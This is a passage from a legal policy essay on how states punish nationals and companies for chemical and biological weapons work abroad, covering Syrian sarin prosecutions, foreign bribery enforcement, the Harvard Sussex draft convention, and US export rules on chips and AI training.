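| Friedrich, Urs and Marco Tinner, Swiss | Switzerland | Territory and nationality; war material law | Convictions in 2012, with no further time in prison |
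| Gerhard Wisser, German, and Daniel Geiges, Swiss | South Africa | Territory; nuclear and non-proliferation law | Guilty pleas and suspended sentences |
| Henk Slebos, Dutch | Netherlands | Territory; export law | One year, mostly suspended, in 2005 |

South Africa prosecuted Wisser, a German, and Geiges, a Swiss, for work they had done there, so its jurisdiction did not depend on their nationality. Lerch's case is closest to what the CWC's drafters had in mind. Germany had Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, extradited and tried him for helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme. His first trial collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence that prosecutors had not disclosed to the defence.

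The Tinners had worked with the CIA, which made prosecuting them awkward for the Swiss government. The government refused to let prosecutors pursue them for illegal dealings with a foreign intelligence service, and ordered the destruction of case files that included nuclear weapon designs. The family eventually accepted convictions under a shortened procedure.

Khan was in Pakistan, the country best placed to try him. He was a Pakistani national and had done much of the work there, so the government had both nationality and territorial jurisdiction. But Khan was a national hero who might have testified about what the army knew, so the government had good reasons to avoid a trial, and a duty to legislate would not have changed them.

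### France and the sarin attacks in Syria

French investigating judges have spent five years on a case against foreigners who acted entirely abroad. The case concerns two sarin attacks near Damascus, on 5 and 21 August 2013. Estimates of the deaths in the second attack range from hundreds to more than 1,500. In March 2021, a Syrian organisation and a woman with French and Syrian nationality filed a complaint together. She said that the attacks had targeted her and her family.

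Reports disagree about the legal basis for the French case. JURIST's *France issues arrest warrants for Syria president and officials* (2023) calls it universal jurisdiction, while the Associated Press' *A former Assad aide detained in France over 2013 chemical attack* (2026) gives the complainant's French nationality as the basis. The second account is more convincing because French law generally allows universal jurisdiction over crimes against humanity only if the suspect lives in France, and none of these suspects did. The case therefore rests on passive personality jurisdiction.

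In November 2023 the judges issued warrants for four men. FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, names them as President Bashar al-Assad, his brother Maher, and two generals, Ghassan Abbas and Bassam al-Hassan. Abbas ran a branch of the Syrian research centre that worked on the weapons, and al-Hassan was its link to the presidential palace. The four are suspected of complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. A charge based on the CWC would have been difficult because Syria did not join the convention until October 2013, two months after the attacks.

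#### The ruling on immunity

French anti-terrorism prosecutors challenged the warrant for Assad, who was still president when the judges issued it. The Paris appeal court upheld the warrant in June 2024, reasoning that gassing one's own population is not a normal function of a head of state and that Syria would never prosecute him.

France's highest criminal court disagreed. In the Court of Cassation's *Ruling of 25 July 2025* (2025), the judges distinguished two kinds of immunity:

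- Personal immunity protects a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister from foreign criminal courts for everything he or she does, in public or private. It ends when the person leaves office.
- Functional immunity protects officials, including former ones, for acts they performed in their official role.

The court found no exception to personal immunity in customary law, even for crimes against humanity, and noted that the CWC has no provision on immunities. It also rejected the argument that France could remove Assad's immunity by refusing to recognise his government, since any state could then prosecute any leader it disliked. It annulled the warrant, and Assad's fall from power in December 2024 could not validate it retrospectively.

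The same ruling allowed judges to issue a new warrant. Assad had lost his personal immunity when he lost office, and the court had decided in another case that day that functional immunity does not apply to genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Euronews reported in *بتهم جرائم حرب.. بشار الأسد تحت الملاحقة القضائية في فرنسا للمرة الثالثة* (2025) that the judges signed the new warrant four days after the ruling. Assad is in Russia, so a French trial would probably have to take place without him.

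Like the International Law Commission's draft articles, the court's exception to functional immunity does not cover the mere making of a weapon.

#### Arrests in 2026

Al-Hassan had moved to Lebanon, where the authorities arrested him north of Beirut in November 2026 on a French warrant. Lebanon handed him over on 2 December. The next day France charged him with complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes and detained him, according to AFP's *France charges Syria ex-general over chemical weapons use* (2026). In France these charges come during the investigation, and the judges still have to decide whether to send him to trial.

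Syria has also begun to act against its own nationals. The National's *Syria detains Assad-era general over sarin gas attack that killed 1,500* (2026) reported the arrest of Adnan Abboud Halawa in April, and Daily Sabah reported the arrest of another former general, Sahl Fajr Hassan, in May. Syria has the strongest claim to jurisdiction because the attacks took place on its territory and the suspects are Syrian. But it had reported no law implementing the CWC by July 2025, so its prosecutors may have to rely on ordinary offences such as murder.

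### Why such cases are rare

Very few people work on chemical or biological weapons, and most of them work for their own government at home. The nationality clause matters only for the much smaller group who do so in another country. Even with perfect enforcement, most states might go decades between cases.

Some of the most likely offenders also act for a government. In 2018 British prosecutors charged two Russians over the Novichok attack in Salisbury. The charges included using and possessing the agent in breach of the Chemical Weapons Act. Britain claimed jurisdiction because the attack took place on its territory. The CWC also required Russia to make such conduct a crime when its nationals commit it abroad. But Britain says the men were Russian military intelligence officers, and Russia, which denies involvement, does not extradite its citizens. A nationality clause relies on the suspect's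 own state to prosecute, and that state won't do so if it ordered the crime.

Evidence held abroad is another obstacle, and prosecutors may have to wait years for it. In Syria, OPCW inspectors collected more than 6,000 documents at sites they visited after the change of government, and the new authorities gave them another 34 boxes in January 2026, more than twelve years after the attacks. Some evidence disappeared even though the new government was cooperating. When inspectors went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that month, they learned that someone had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

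When prosecutors do have a suspect, they can often bring a simpler charge than a weapons offence. For an export offence, they may need to show only that the goods left without a licence, as in Antwerp. A terrorism charge may require only membership of a banned group. The OPCW has attributed one chemical attack in Syria to Islamic State, which recruited thousands of foreigners, many of them from States Parties to the CWC. A country's courts could convict a citizen who worked on the group's weapons of belonging to it, without establishing what work he did. Israel, which has signed the CWC but not ratified it, used security law to prosecute Nahum Manbar, a businessman who sold Iran materials and know-how for chemical weapons. A court sentenced him to sixteen years in 1998 for aiding an enemy state.

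Counting only convictions under the CWC's implementing laws is misleading, because prosecutors can bring easier charges, such as terrorism. A state that jails one of its own chemists for terrorism has dealt with the conduct that the nationality clause was meant to prevent. But these other charges fail when a national emigrates, makes a weapon with local ingredients, belongs to no terrorist group and hasn't yet harmed anyone, which is the case where the clause is most useful.

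### Help for investigators and prosecutors

The OPCW's Executive Council recognised in 2017 that the organisation has a role in helping States Parties investigate and prosecute non-State actors. Most of this help is training. In June 2025 the OPCW held a two-day workshop in Ankara on enforcing the convention and chemical security laws. Those invited included prosecutors, police and regulators, and 23 delegates from six countries attended. An advanced course in Côte d'Ivoire that April taught officials from French-speaking African states how to investigate chemical incidents. The OPCW also contributes to courses run by a UN crime research institute on criminalising work on chemical and biological weapons.

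The OPCW's laboratories may be more useful in court. A prosecutor has to prove what a substance is, and the defence will attack any weakness in the testing. The OPCW has approved 29 laboratories in 24 countries to analyse environmental samples and 19 in 14 countries to analyse samples from the human body. It also trains customs chemists and has set up an expert group on chemical forensics, which can help trace an agent to its source.

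The OPCW's investigators can also identify those responsible for an attack. By January 2026 they had issued four reports blaming the Syrian armed forces and one blaming Islamic State. These reports are not criminal verdicts, but they can give prosecutors leads. They help little when a chemist has made a weapon that nobody has used, because the investigations begin only after an attack.

### Whether an unused law can deter

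A lack of convictions under the nationality clause could mean either that the law deters people or that nobody enforces it. Supporters of the clause can argue that it deters, since there would be nobody to prosecute if every chemist offered work by a foreign weapons programme refused it for fear of prison at home.

Van Anraat's case offers some evidence both for and against deterrence. The Court of Appeal found that many, if not all, of Iraq's other suppliers withdrew as international pressure grew, and that the last of them had stopped by the end of 1984. Commercial traders can evidently be deterred even without a global treaty or a likely prison sentence. But van Anraat kept supplying Iraq for profit, and his deliveries were enough to keep the programme going. Deterring most suppliers in such a trade may therefore achieve very little if one remains.

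A lack of prosecutions can mean that a law is not being enforced, as the history of foreign bribery cases shows. The United States made it a crime to bribe foreign officials in 1977, and for more than two decades prosecutors brought only a few cases a year, although bribery was common in many export markets. Cases multiplied in the 2000s under much the same statute, once the authorities put more effort into enforcing it. The early shortage of cases was due far more to neglect than to obedience. The comparison is limited because there was plenty of independent evidence of bribery, and there is much less of private citizens making chemical weapons abroad.

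Four kinds of evidence could help to separate deterrence from neglect:

- Refusals: chemists or firms that turned down work and gave the law as a reason, in interviews, company compliance files or intercepted messages from recruiters.
- Who takes the work: if the law deters, known foreign helpers of weapons programmes should come disproportionately from the 61 States Parties that have not fully extended their criminal law to nationals abroad, after allowing for how many chemists each country has.
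- Change over time: a fall in a country's nationals working on foreign programmes after it passed such a law, compared with similar countries that had not. Germany after November 1990 would be an obvious case to study, though tighter export controls and the scandal itself would be difficult to separate from the new offence.
- Official files: whether police opened an investigation when intelligence services or inspectors reported a national working on such weapons, and whether the state asked other governments for evidence.

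The official files would be the easiest to collect. The OPCW could add questions on investigations, requests for legal assistance and prosecutions to its annual form. The answers would distinguish a state that had examined ten credible reports and found no crime from one that had never assigned anyone to read such reports. Governments might refuse to give details of intelligence cases, but many could supply totals.

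Without such figures, the small number of offenders and the availability of other charges explain most of the missing cases better than deterrence. The law probably does deter some people, especially traders and professionals who want to keep a business, a licence or a family home in their own country. It can have little effect on people who work under a government's protection or who have never heard of it.

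## Companies and foreigners: what the duty leaves out

The CWC requires a State Party to punish companies for prohibited work on its territory, but its nationality clause covers only natural persons who hold the state's nationality. The clause therefore does not require a state to punish one of its companies for prohibited work in another country, or a foreign resident who does that work for the company.

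Suppose a chemical company with its registered office in a State Party has a branch in a country with no law against chemical weapons. The branch makes a precursor, an ingredient of nerve agent, and sells it to a government for its weapons programme. No one who works at the branch is a citizen of the State Party. Under the CWC, a precursor made for that purpose counts as a chemical weapon, and a branch, unlike a subsidiary, is legally part of the company. The company has therefore made a chemical weapon, but the clause does not oblige its home state to have a law punishing it.

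When a company hires a foreigner to run a branch abroad, the manager's own state must cover the manager's conduct if that state has joined the convention. But it may have little interest in the case, and the company's records and profits are elsewhere. If the manager were a citizen of the company's home state, that state would have to cover the same work. A company can thus keep its branch outside its home state's duty by hiring foreigners to run it.

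### Charging the directors at home

If the directors knew about the contract, their home state can probably charge them, because the ban that applies on its territory also covers helping or inducing someone else to make chemical weapons. A director who tells the branch to accept the order induces a prohibited activity while at headquarters in the home state, and a finance officer there who knowingly pays for the equipment assists one. The company may face the same charge if headquarters supplied the money.

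Unless the home state has worded its offence to close the loophole that Britain closed in 2001, the directors may have committed no crime by helping a foreigner abroad. If the directors take the decision at a meeting abroad, the nationality clause covers only those who are nationals.

The case is harder if a manager took the order without telling anyone at headquarters. Nobody at home ordered or helped with the work, so there is no conduct on home territory to charge, even though the company kept the profit. Some states have solved this problem for bribery by making it an offence for a company to fail to prevent a bribe. Under Britain's 2010 law, a company is liable if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe for its benefit anywhere in the world, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Australia created a similar offence in 2024, according to the OECD's *Public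 Summary Record* (2025). The CWC does not require states to create an offence of this kind.

Even when prosecutors can identify the individuals, they have a practical reason to want a case against the company, because a company with offices and bank accounts at home cannot disappear for years as a person can. BizJet, an American aircraft maintenance company, agreed in 2012 to pay $11.8 million for bribing officials in Latin America. Its former sales manager pleaded guilty only in October 2026, after Panama's border police and Interpol had found him that May, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

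### How other treaties reach companies

Governments have accepted wider duties over companies in treaties on other crimes. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, covers companies and individuals who bribe foreign officials to win business. Its parties are the 38 mostly wealthy members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and eight other countries.

Article 2 of that convention requires each party to establish the liability of legal persons for foreign bribery, in accordance with its legal principles. If a party's law does not recognise corporate crime, Article 3 lets it use non-criminal sanctions, as long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Article 4 requires jurisdiction over bribery committed wholly or partly on the party's territory. Under the same article, a party that prosecutes its nationals for other offences abroad must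 also do so for foreign bribery, on the same principles.

This last duty is weaker than the CWC's nationality clause, because a country that never prosecutes its nationals for acts abroad does not have to start. Article 4 also leaves open whether "nationals" includes companies, though the OECD's reviewers have pressed governments to cover them. In practice, the territorial rule covers much of this conduct. The official commentary on the convention recommends interpreting that rule broadly, without requiring an extensive physical connection with the country, so an email or a payment from headquarters may be enough.

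Article 5 of the 1999 Terrorist Financing Convention, by contrast, requires a state to be able to hold a legal entity liable if the entity is located on its territory or organised under its laws, and if a person responsible for managing or controlling it has committed the offence in that capacity. The liability may be criminal, civil or administrative. The article sets no condition on the manager's nationality or on where the manager acted, though a state could argue that it applies only to offences over which the state already has jurisdiction.

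A 2005 protocol to the main treaty on unlawful acts at sea uses almost the same wording. It makes it an offence to transport biological or chemical weapons by ship, knowing what they are, and its definition of a chemical weapon includes precursors. If the branch in the example shipped its precursor across the sea, the company's home state would need a way to hold the company liable, provided the state had joined the protocol and the branch manager counted as someone responsible for managing the company. A branch manager may be too junior to count. The protocol does not cover making the precursor, and far fewer states have joined it than the CWC.

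| Treaty | Companies covered | What makes a company liable | Must the liability be criminal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CWC, Article VII(1) | Those on the state's territory | Prohibited activity there | Penal law, possibly with administrative sanctions |
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, Articles 2 to 4 | Left to national law | Foreign bribery partly on the territory, or abroad if the state prosecutes its nationals for acts abroad | No, if national law has no corporate crime |
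| Terrorist Financing Convention, Article 5 | Those located in the state or organised under its laws | A manager or controller finances terrorism in that role | No |
| 2005 protocol on unlawful acts at sea | Those located in the state or organised under its laws | A manager or controller commits an offence under the treaty in that role | No |

The three other treaties let each state choose the form of liability, which removed an obstacle for countries such as Germany, whose criminal law does not apply to companies. The CWC could have done the same. None of the treaties makes a parent company automatically liable for a foreign subsidiary, so a test based on where a company is incorporated still leaves out the conduct of subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

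### Foreign bribery as a test

Foreign bribery offers the best evidence of whether states will pursue their own firms for conduct abroad. As with the weapons work in the example, the conduct takes place in a country that may not want to investigate it, and the witnesses and records are often there too. Prosecuting may also hurt the home state, because its company could lose contracts to foreign competitors. Under Article 5 of the OECD convention, investigations and prosecutions must not be influenced by "considerations of national economic interest," the effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the company.

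Article 5 has not always worked. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office stopped investigating BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer, over its contracts with Saudi Arabia, after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The government justified this on grounds of national security, which Article 5 does not mention. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2008 that the decision was lawful.

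#### Peer review

The parties monitor one another through the Working Group on Bribery, which meets four times a year. Reviewers from other member countries examine a party's laws and, in later phases, how it applies them. They visit the country and hear from companies, academics and civil society before reporting. The country under review cannot block the findings, because the group adopts its reports by "consensus minus one", according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. The OPCW has no comparable review of national prosecutions.

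If a country does too little, the group can write to its ministers, send a mission to its capital or criticise it publicly. The strongest measure mentioned in the OECD's *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery* is a due diligence warning, which tells foreign businesses to take extra care when dealing with the country's companies. At its March 2025 meeting, the group asked Germany for a report on its plans to reform corporate liability and rejected Poland's action plan as insufficient. It also noted that Mexico had no foreign bribery investigations under way.

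Such pressure seems to change laws more readily than it produces cases. After its 2013 review, Belgium gave prosecutors more time to bring bribery charges, widened corporate liability and made it easier to prosecute corruption abroad. But Belga News Agency's *OECD* reported that in the years to 2025 Belgian courts convicted only five individuals and sanctioned no companies. Spain had fully carried out 15 of the group's 70 recommendations and had not carried out 34 at all, according to the National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). Spanish prosecutors have fifteen years to bring a case against an individual but only five against a company. The article describes a case in which the individuals faced prosecution but the charges against their company came too late.

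#### Who has imposed sanctions

By the end of 2024, the parties had sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). These totals include settlements as well as convictions. Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind, more than 25 years after the convention entered into force.

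New cases against companies rose from about 12 a year through 2021 to 17 a year over the next three years, while new sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year to 22. The OECD links the growth in corporate cases to the wider use of settlements, in which a company typically pays a penalty and promises reforms to avoid a trial.

The OECD's table for individual countries, which runs to the end of 2021, shows how few of them account for most of the sanctions.

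| Party | Individuals sanctioned | Companies sanctioned | Share of world exports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 122 | 155 | 9.0% |
| France | 23 | 23 | 3.2% |
| United Kingdom | 25 | 16 | 3.1% |
| Germany | 354 | 12 | 7.3% |
| Switzerland | 14 | 12 | 2.1% |
| Italy | 19 | 9 | 2.5% |
| South Korea | 25 | 9 | 2.7% |
| Netherlands | 2 | 9 | 3.1% |
| Japan | 13 | 2 | 3.3% |
| The other 35 parties | 90 | 17 | 27.7% |

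The United States imposed 59 per cent of the sanctions on companies, and Germany and the United States together imposed 69 per cent of those on individuals. The 35 parties in the last row, which supplied more than a quarter of the world's exports, had sanctioned 17 companies between them in almost 23 years. Twenty-seven of the 44 parties at the time had not sanctioned any company in criminal proceedings. One of the 27, Brazil, has no criminal liability for companies.

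Germany's total includes some related offences, and it counts people whose cases ended without a conviction after they met conditions such as a payment to charity. The American total includes many foreign companies, because the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) also applies to firms with shares on American stock exchanges and to some conduct on American territory. The figure of 155 companies therefore overstates how often the United States has pursued its own firms. American prosecutors also appear to have handled cases that other countries had a duty to bring.

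Nobody knows how many bribes companies pay, so these figures cannot show what share of offenders the authorities catch. Still, differences in honesty are unlikely to explain why the table is so uneven. Spain, with nearly 2 per cent of world exports, had sanctioned two individuals and no companies by the end of 2021, while Switzerland, with a similar share, had sanctioned 14 individuals and 12 companies. Most parties passed the required law, but far fewer used it regularly.

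### The American pause of 2025

Enforcement that depends so heavily on one country is vulnerable to a change of government there. On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the FCPA for 180 days while it reviewed its policy. Prosecutors could open new cases only with the Attorney General's specific approval. According to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*, the administration argued that enforcement had become excessive and unpredictable and was harming American competitiveness and national security. Two former chairs of the Working Group, Drago Kos and Mark Pieth, helped write a letter of protest to the Attorney General.

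The order is hard to reconcile with Article 5, which rules out considerations of national economic interest. It called for guidelines that would prioritise "American economic competitiveness with respect to other nations", as quoted in Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights: Winter 2026*. The United States could reply that Article 5 also leaves enforcement subject to each party's own rules and principles, and that every government has to set priorities. That would be a good defence of concentrating on the largest bribes, but a weaker one of a policy justified partly by the commercial position of a country's own firms.

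In March 2025 the United States explained the order to the Working Group, and other parties expressed concern. The group invited the United States to report again in June. The Justice Department effectively ended the pause on 9 June, when it issued new guidelines telling prosecutors to concentrate on cases that involve drug cartels, harm to American companies, national security or serious misconduct.

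Enforcement resumed at a much lower level. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counted seven Justice Department actions in 2025, the fewest since the law firm began keeping records in 2010. Two of the seven were against companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases under the same law, brought none. The department's website listed 24 actions for 2024 and 65 for 2019, according to JURIST's *Trump administration pauses prosecutions of individuals and entities bribing foreign officials* (2025). The two sources may count cases differently, and the number had been falling for most of the period, but the 2025 drop is too large for either to explain. The department's foreign bribery unit lost about a third of its prosecutors after the start of 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

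In one of the few corporate matters in 2025, the department found that Liberty Mutual, an American insurer, had paid about $1.47 million in bribes to officials at state-owned banks in India through its Indian subsidiary. It declined to prosecute because the company had come forward under a disclosure policy. But it treated the bribes as the parent's own, so operating through a separate company abroad does not necessarily shield a parent from liability.

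The low numbers continued in 2026. In *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, McBride found a single corporate action for the year on the department's website, which was last updated in July. Scoular agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes that customs brokers had paid to Mexican officials on its behalf. Unknown to Scoular's staff, some of the money had reached people associated with a cartel, which made the case a good fit for the new priorities. The department continued to prosecute individuals but also asked courts to dismiss some prominent cases from before the change of policy, as Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights: Summer 2026* reported.

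Critics saw effects beyond the number of cases. In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026), a former anti-corruption coordinator at the State Department, argued that the pause and the staff cuts had weakened American leadership against corruption. The National Law Review (2025) objected that the United States was now pursuing foreign targets ahead of its own companies. That would reverse the purpose of a duty based on nationality, under which a state answers for its own firms first.

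Other countries may take over some of the enforcement. In April 2026 the European Union adopted an anti-corruption directive that requires its members to provide for corporate fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million, according to the National Law Review's *The EU's New Anti-Corruption Directive* (2026). Members have two years to put it into national law. Several have had adequate bribery laws for decades but rarely used them against companies, so higher fines alone may not change much.

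### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

A proposal from the Harvard Sussex Program would close most of the CWC's gap for foreigners and part of its gap for companies. The program, an academic group led by the biologist Matthew Meselson at Harvard and the weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson at Sussex, began work on the proposal in 1996. The group consulted lawyers and officials in workshops at Harvard and in Cambridge, England, and published a text in its quarterly journal, *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998).

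The Harvard Sussex Program's *Draft Convention* would make it an international crime to knowingly develop, make, obtain, keep, pass on or use a biological or chemical weapon. It would also cover anyone who helps with this work, threatens to use the weapons or builds a factory for them. Ordering someone else to do the work would be a separate offence. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains that courts might infer this offence from other provisions, but that the drafters included it to deter people in power. A director who ordered a foreign branch to do the work would commit this offence.

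Each party would have to establish jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory or by its nationals anywhere, and over offences meant to harm the state or its nationals. It would also need jurisdiction over the use of a weapon, whatever the nationality of the attacker or the victims.

Under the draft's most important rule, a party that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". The rule covers every offence in the draft, including making a weapon that nobody has used. The foreign branch manager could therefore live safely in a country outside the treaty, but would risk arrest when travelling to any country that had joined it.

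Several other articles deal with problems that weaken the CWC's clause:

- All parties would have the same offences, so double criminality would rarely prevent extradition.
- A party could not refuse to extradite or assist on the ground that the offence was political.
- An official position or a superior's order would be no defence, though the commentary accepts that serving heads of state would keep their immunity.
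- Parties would report the outcome of each prosecution to the UN Secretary-General, which would produce the records of trials that neither weapons convention collects.

#### The case for it

Supporters argue that these crimes belong with hijacking, hostage-taking and torture, for which states have already accepted similar duties. Meselson and Robinson made this case in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons Under International Criminal Law* (2004). They wrote that the hostile use of disease or poison threatens all states and future generations, so every state has a right and a responsibility to act against it.

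The draft would also cover government scientists and the officials who direct them, whom Resolution 1540 largely leaves out. These are the people most likely to make such weapons on a large scale. Their own government will not prosecute them while it supports the programme, but they might hesitate to join if joining meant they could never again travel safely abroad for a conference or medical treatment.

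The commentary adds that separate national laws produce uneven results, sometimes within one country. In New Zealand, the maximum sentence was ten years for biological weapons offences and life for chemical ones. The draft would do little about that disparity, since it specifies only "appropriate penalties".

#### The objections

The duty to extradite or prosecute could put a small country in a difficult position if a weapons scientist from a powerful state passed through its airport. The Torture Convention has the same rule, and a reluctant government can delay complying for many years. Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. The International Court of Justice held in 2012 that Senegal had breached its duty to submit his case for prosecution, and a special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016. The Harvard Sussex draft would also let parties take disputes to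 the International Court of Justice, so they could enforce the duty to some extent, though perhaps only after decades.

Another difficulty is the defence for a person who "reasonably believed" that the work was lawful. The drafters included it to protect unwitting subordinates. However, a government with a secret weapons programme can tell its scientists that the research is defensive, and many of them could plausibly claim to have believed it. But without the defence, honest researchers who study dangerous germs might fear prosecution abroad.

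The draft is weaker on companies than the OECD convention. It defines a "person" to include a legal entity only "to the extent consistent with internal law as to criminal responsibility", so a country whose law does not hold companies criminally responsible would not have to punish them at all. The OECD convention would require that country to impose another kind of sanction. Where national law does hold companies criminally responsible, the draft would oblige a state to cover its companies' conduct abroad, which the CWC does not require.

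#### Why states have not adopted it

The draft came closest to official backing in 2002. The Netherlands presented it to a group of European Union legal experts that January, and several delegations commented favourably. In April, a British consultation paper on biological weapons included a treaty of this kind among eleven possible measures, and in November the Foreign Office told Parliament that the government would be ready to see the draft taken forward. The commentary on the draft, which was still being updated in 2008, names no other government that had publicly taken note of the proposal. It suggests that sponsors could take the text to the UN General Assembly or call their own conference, as supporters of the landmine ban had done in 1997.

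The governments have explained little about why the proposal stalled, but its timing was poor. The United States had rejected the BWC protocol in 2001 and was campaigning against the new International Criminal Court, so a treaty that exposed officials to foreign courts had little chance of American support. In November 2001, President Bush did propose that the BWC's parties pass strict criminal laws with strong extradition requirements. Bush's plan shared much of the draft treaty's aim, but each state would have acted through its own legislation.

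Resolution 1540 in 2004 and the protocol on unlawful acts at sea in 2005 then dealt with the terrorists and traffickers who worried governments most. That left mainly the part that threatened states' own officials, which governments found least attractive. Nuclear-armed states may also have worried that an argument for prosecuting everyone who works on one kind of indiscriminate weapon could later be applied to nuclear weapons.

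## Current rules and treaty proposals on AI work done abroad

No treaty requires a state to punish its nationals or companies for developing AI in another country. The closest existing law is an American export regulation that bars "US persons" from supporting chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world without a licence. Since 2022, the US government has also used it to restrict help for advanced chipmaking in China.

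### The US persons rule

Most export controls apply to goods, software and technical information, but section 744.6 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to people's activities. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it. Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.5* reproduces a related section, which covers the weapons-related activities of US persons "wherever located".

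A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee with protected status, a company organised under American law or anyone physically in the United States. The definition is wider than the one in the American criminal statutes on chemical and biological weapons, and it includes a company's foreign branches. An American chemical company would therefore break the rule if its overseas branch made a nerve agent precursor for a weapons programme, even if only foreigners worked there. The definition excludes subsidiaries incorporated abroad but still covers Americans who work for them.

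*Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, currently bars unlicensed support for designing, producing, maintaining or repairing chemical or biological weapons "in or by any country or destination worldwide". The matching bans on nuclear and missile work apply only to certain countries. Support includes moving foreign-made goods between two foreign countries and "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the weapons work, so a chemist can break the rule by taking a job.

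BIS must refuse a licence if the support would make a material contribution to the weapons work. A licence does not protect its holder from prosecution under the criminal statutes. A wilful violation of the export rules carries up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

American prosecutors have charged people under a similar rule for technical work abroad. In September 2021 three former members of the US military or intelligence services, one of whom had given up his citizenship, agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve charges over hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. The export charges came under the State Department's arms regulations, which treat providing some kinds of expertise as a defence service that needs a licence. Although the men avoided trial, the case shows that export law can apply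 to someone who supplies only expertise.

### The extension to advanced chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control what US persons do in connection with a short list of subjects. These include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Computer chips and AI are not on the list, so BIS could apply these controls to either one only through a link to a listed subject.

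An existing US rule allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to notify US persons that a particular activity might amount to support for weapons work and therefore needed a licence. In October 2022, BIS used this power to announce that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve 'support'" for weapons of mass destruction. US persons then needed a licence to service machines in a Chinese factory making such chips, whether or not the chips would go into a weapon.

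The restrictions now cover Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under an American arms embargo and include China. They apply to US persons who authorise or make deliveries of certain foreign-made items, or who service the equipment. Clerical staff who arrange shipping or prepare financial documents are exempt.

Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop supporting customers in China. The American suppliers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large Chinese chipmaker. Yangtze Memory also asked some of its American employees to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese semiconductor companies that month.

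This is good evidence that a restriction on nationals can change what people do even if no one is prosecuted, but weaker evidence that this one slowed Chinese chipmaking, because BIS tightened its equipment controls at the same time. People can also escape the rule by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report published in 2025 listed him as Chinese.

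In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans from licensing if they work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, provided that no firm from China or another restricted country holds a majority stake. The exemption applies only to the chip provisions. The eCFR gives the example of a freelancer who needs no licence when working for such a company but needs one for restricted work for a company based elsewhere. Whether an American needs a licence to repair a machine in a Chinese factory can therefore depend on which company they work for.

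### Training AI models for foreign firms

On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance that applied its existing rules to AI training and listed three activities that might need a licence (BIS, 2025). The first two are supplying advanced chips and allowing a new use of chips already abroad. The third is a US person's support, service or employment that may help train AI models for companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

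The guidance does not ban Americans from working for Chinese AI companies, but they need a licence if they know that the model will serve a weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence purpose. Under the export rules, knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, and a person cannot escape the requirement by refusing to look. An American who trains a customer service model in Shanghai, with no sign of military use, probably needs no licence under this guidance. The answer is less clear if the employer also sells to China's security services.

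According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), the BIS guidance gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger licensing requirements, even though it was not a regulation. Because BIS had announced that it believed AI training could help military intelligence, a company would find it harder to claim ignorance. The effect on individual engineers is less clear, and there is no well-known case of an American punished for training a model abroad.

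According to the eCFR in August 2026, BIS had last amended the US persons rule in January 2025. In its main change of 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies in restricted countries from remotely using advanced American chips in data centres elsewhere. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

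Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company from a restricted country. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many AI developers have used for training. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and can cover chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

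The rule covers any customer whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a restricted country. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid it by renting chips through a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore, as it could if the rule depended on where the customer was incorporated. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on behalf of companies from restricted countries. An American firm that supplies the chips can still come under the rule, but its nationality does not determine whether it does.

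### Limits on investment abroad

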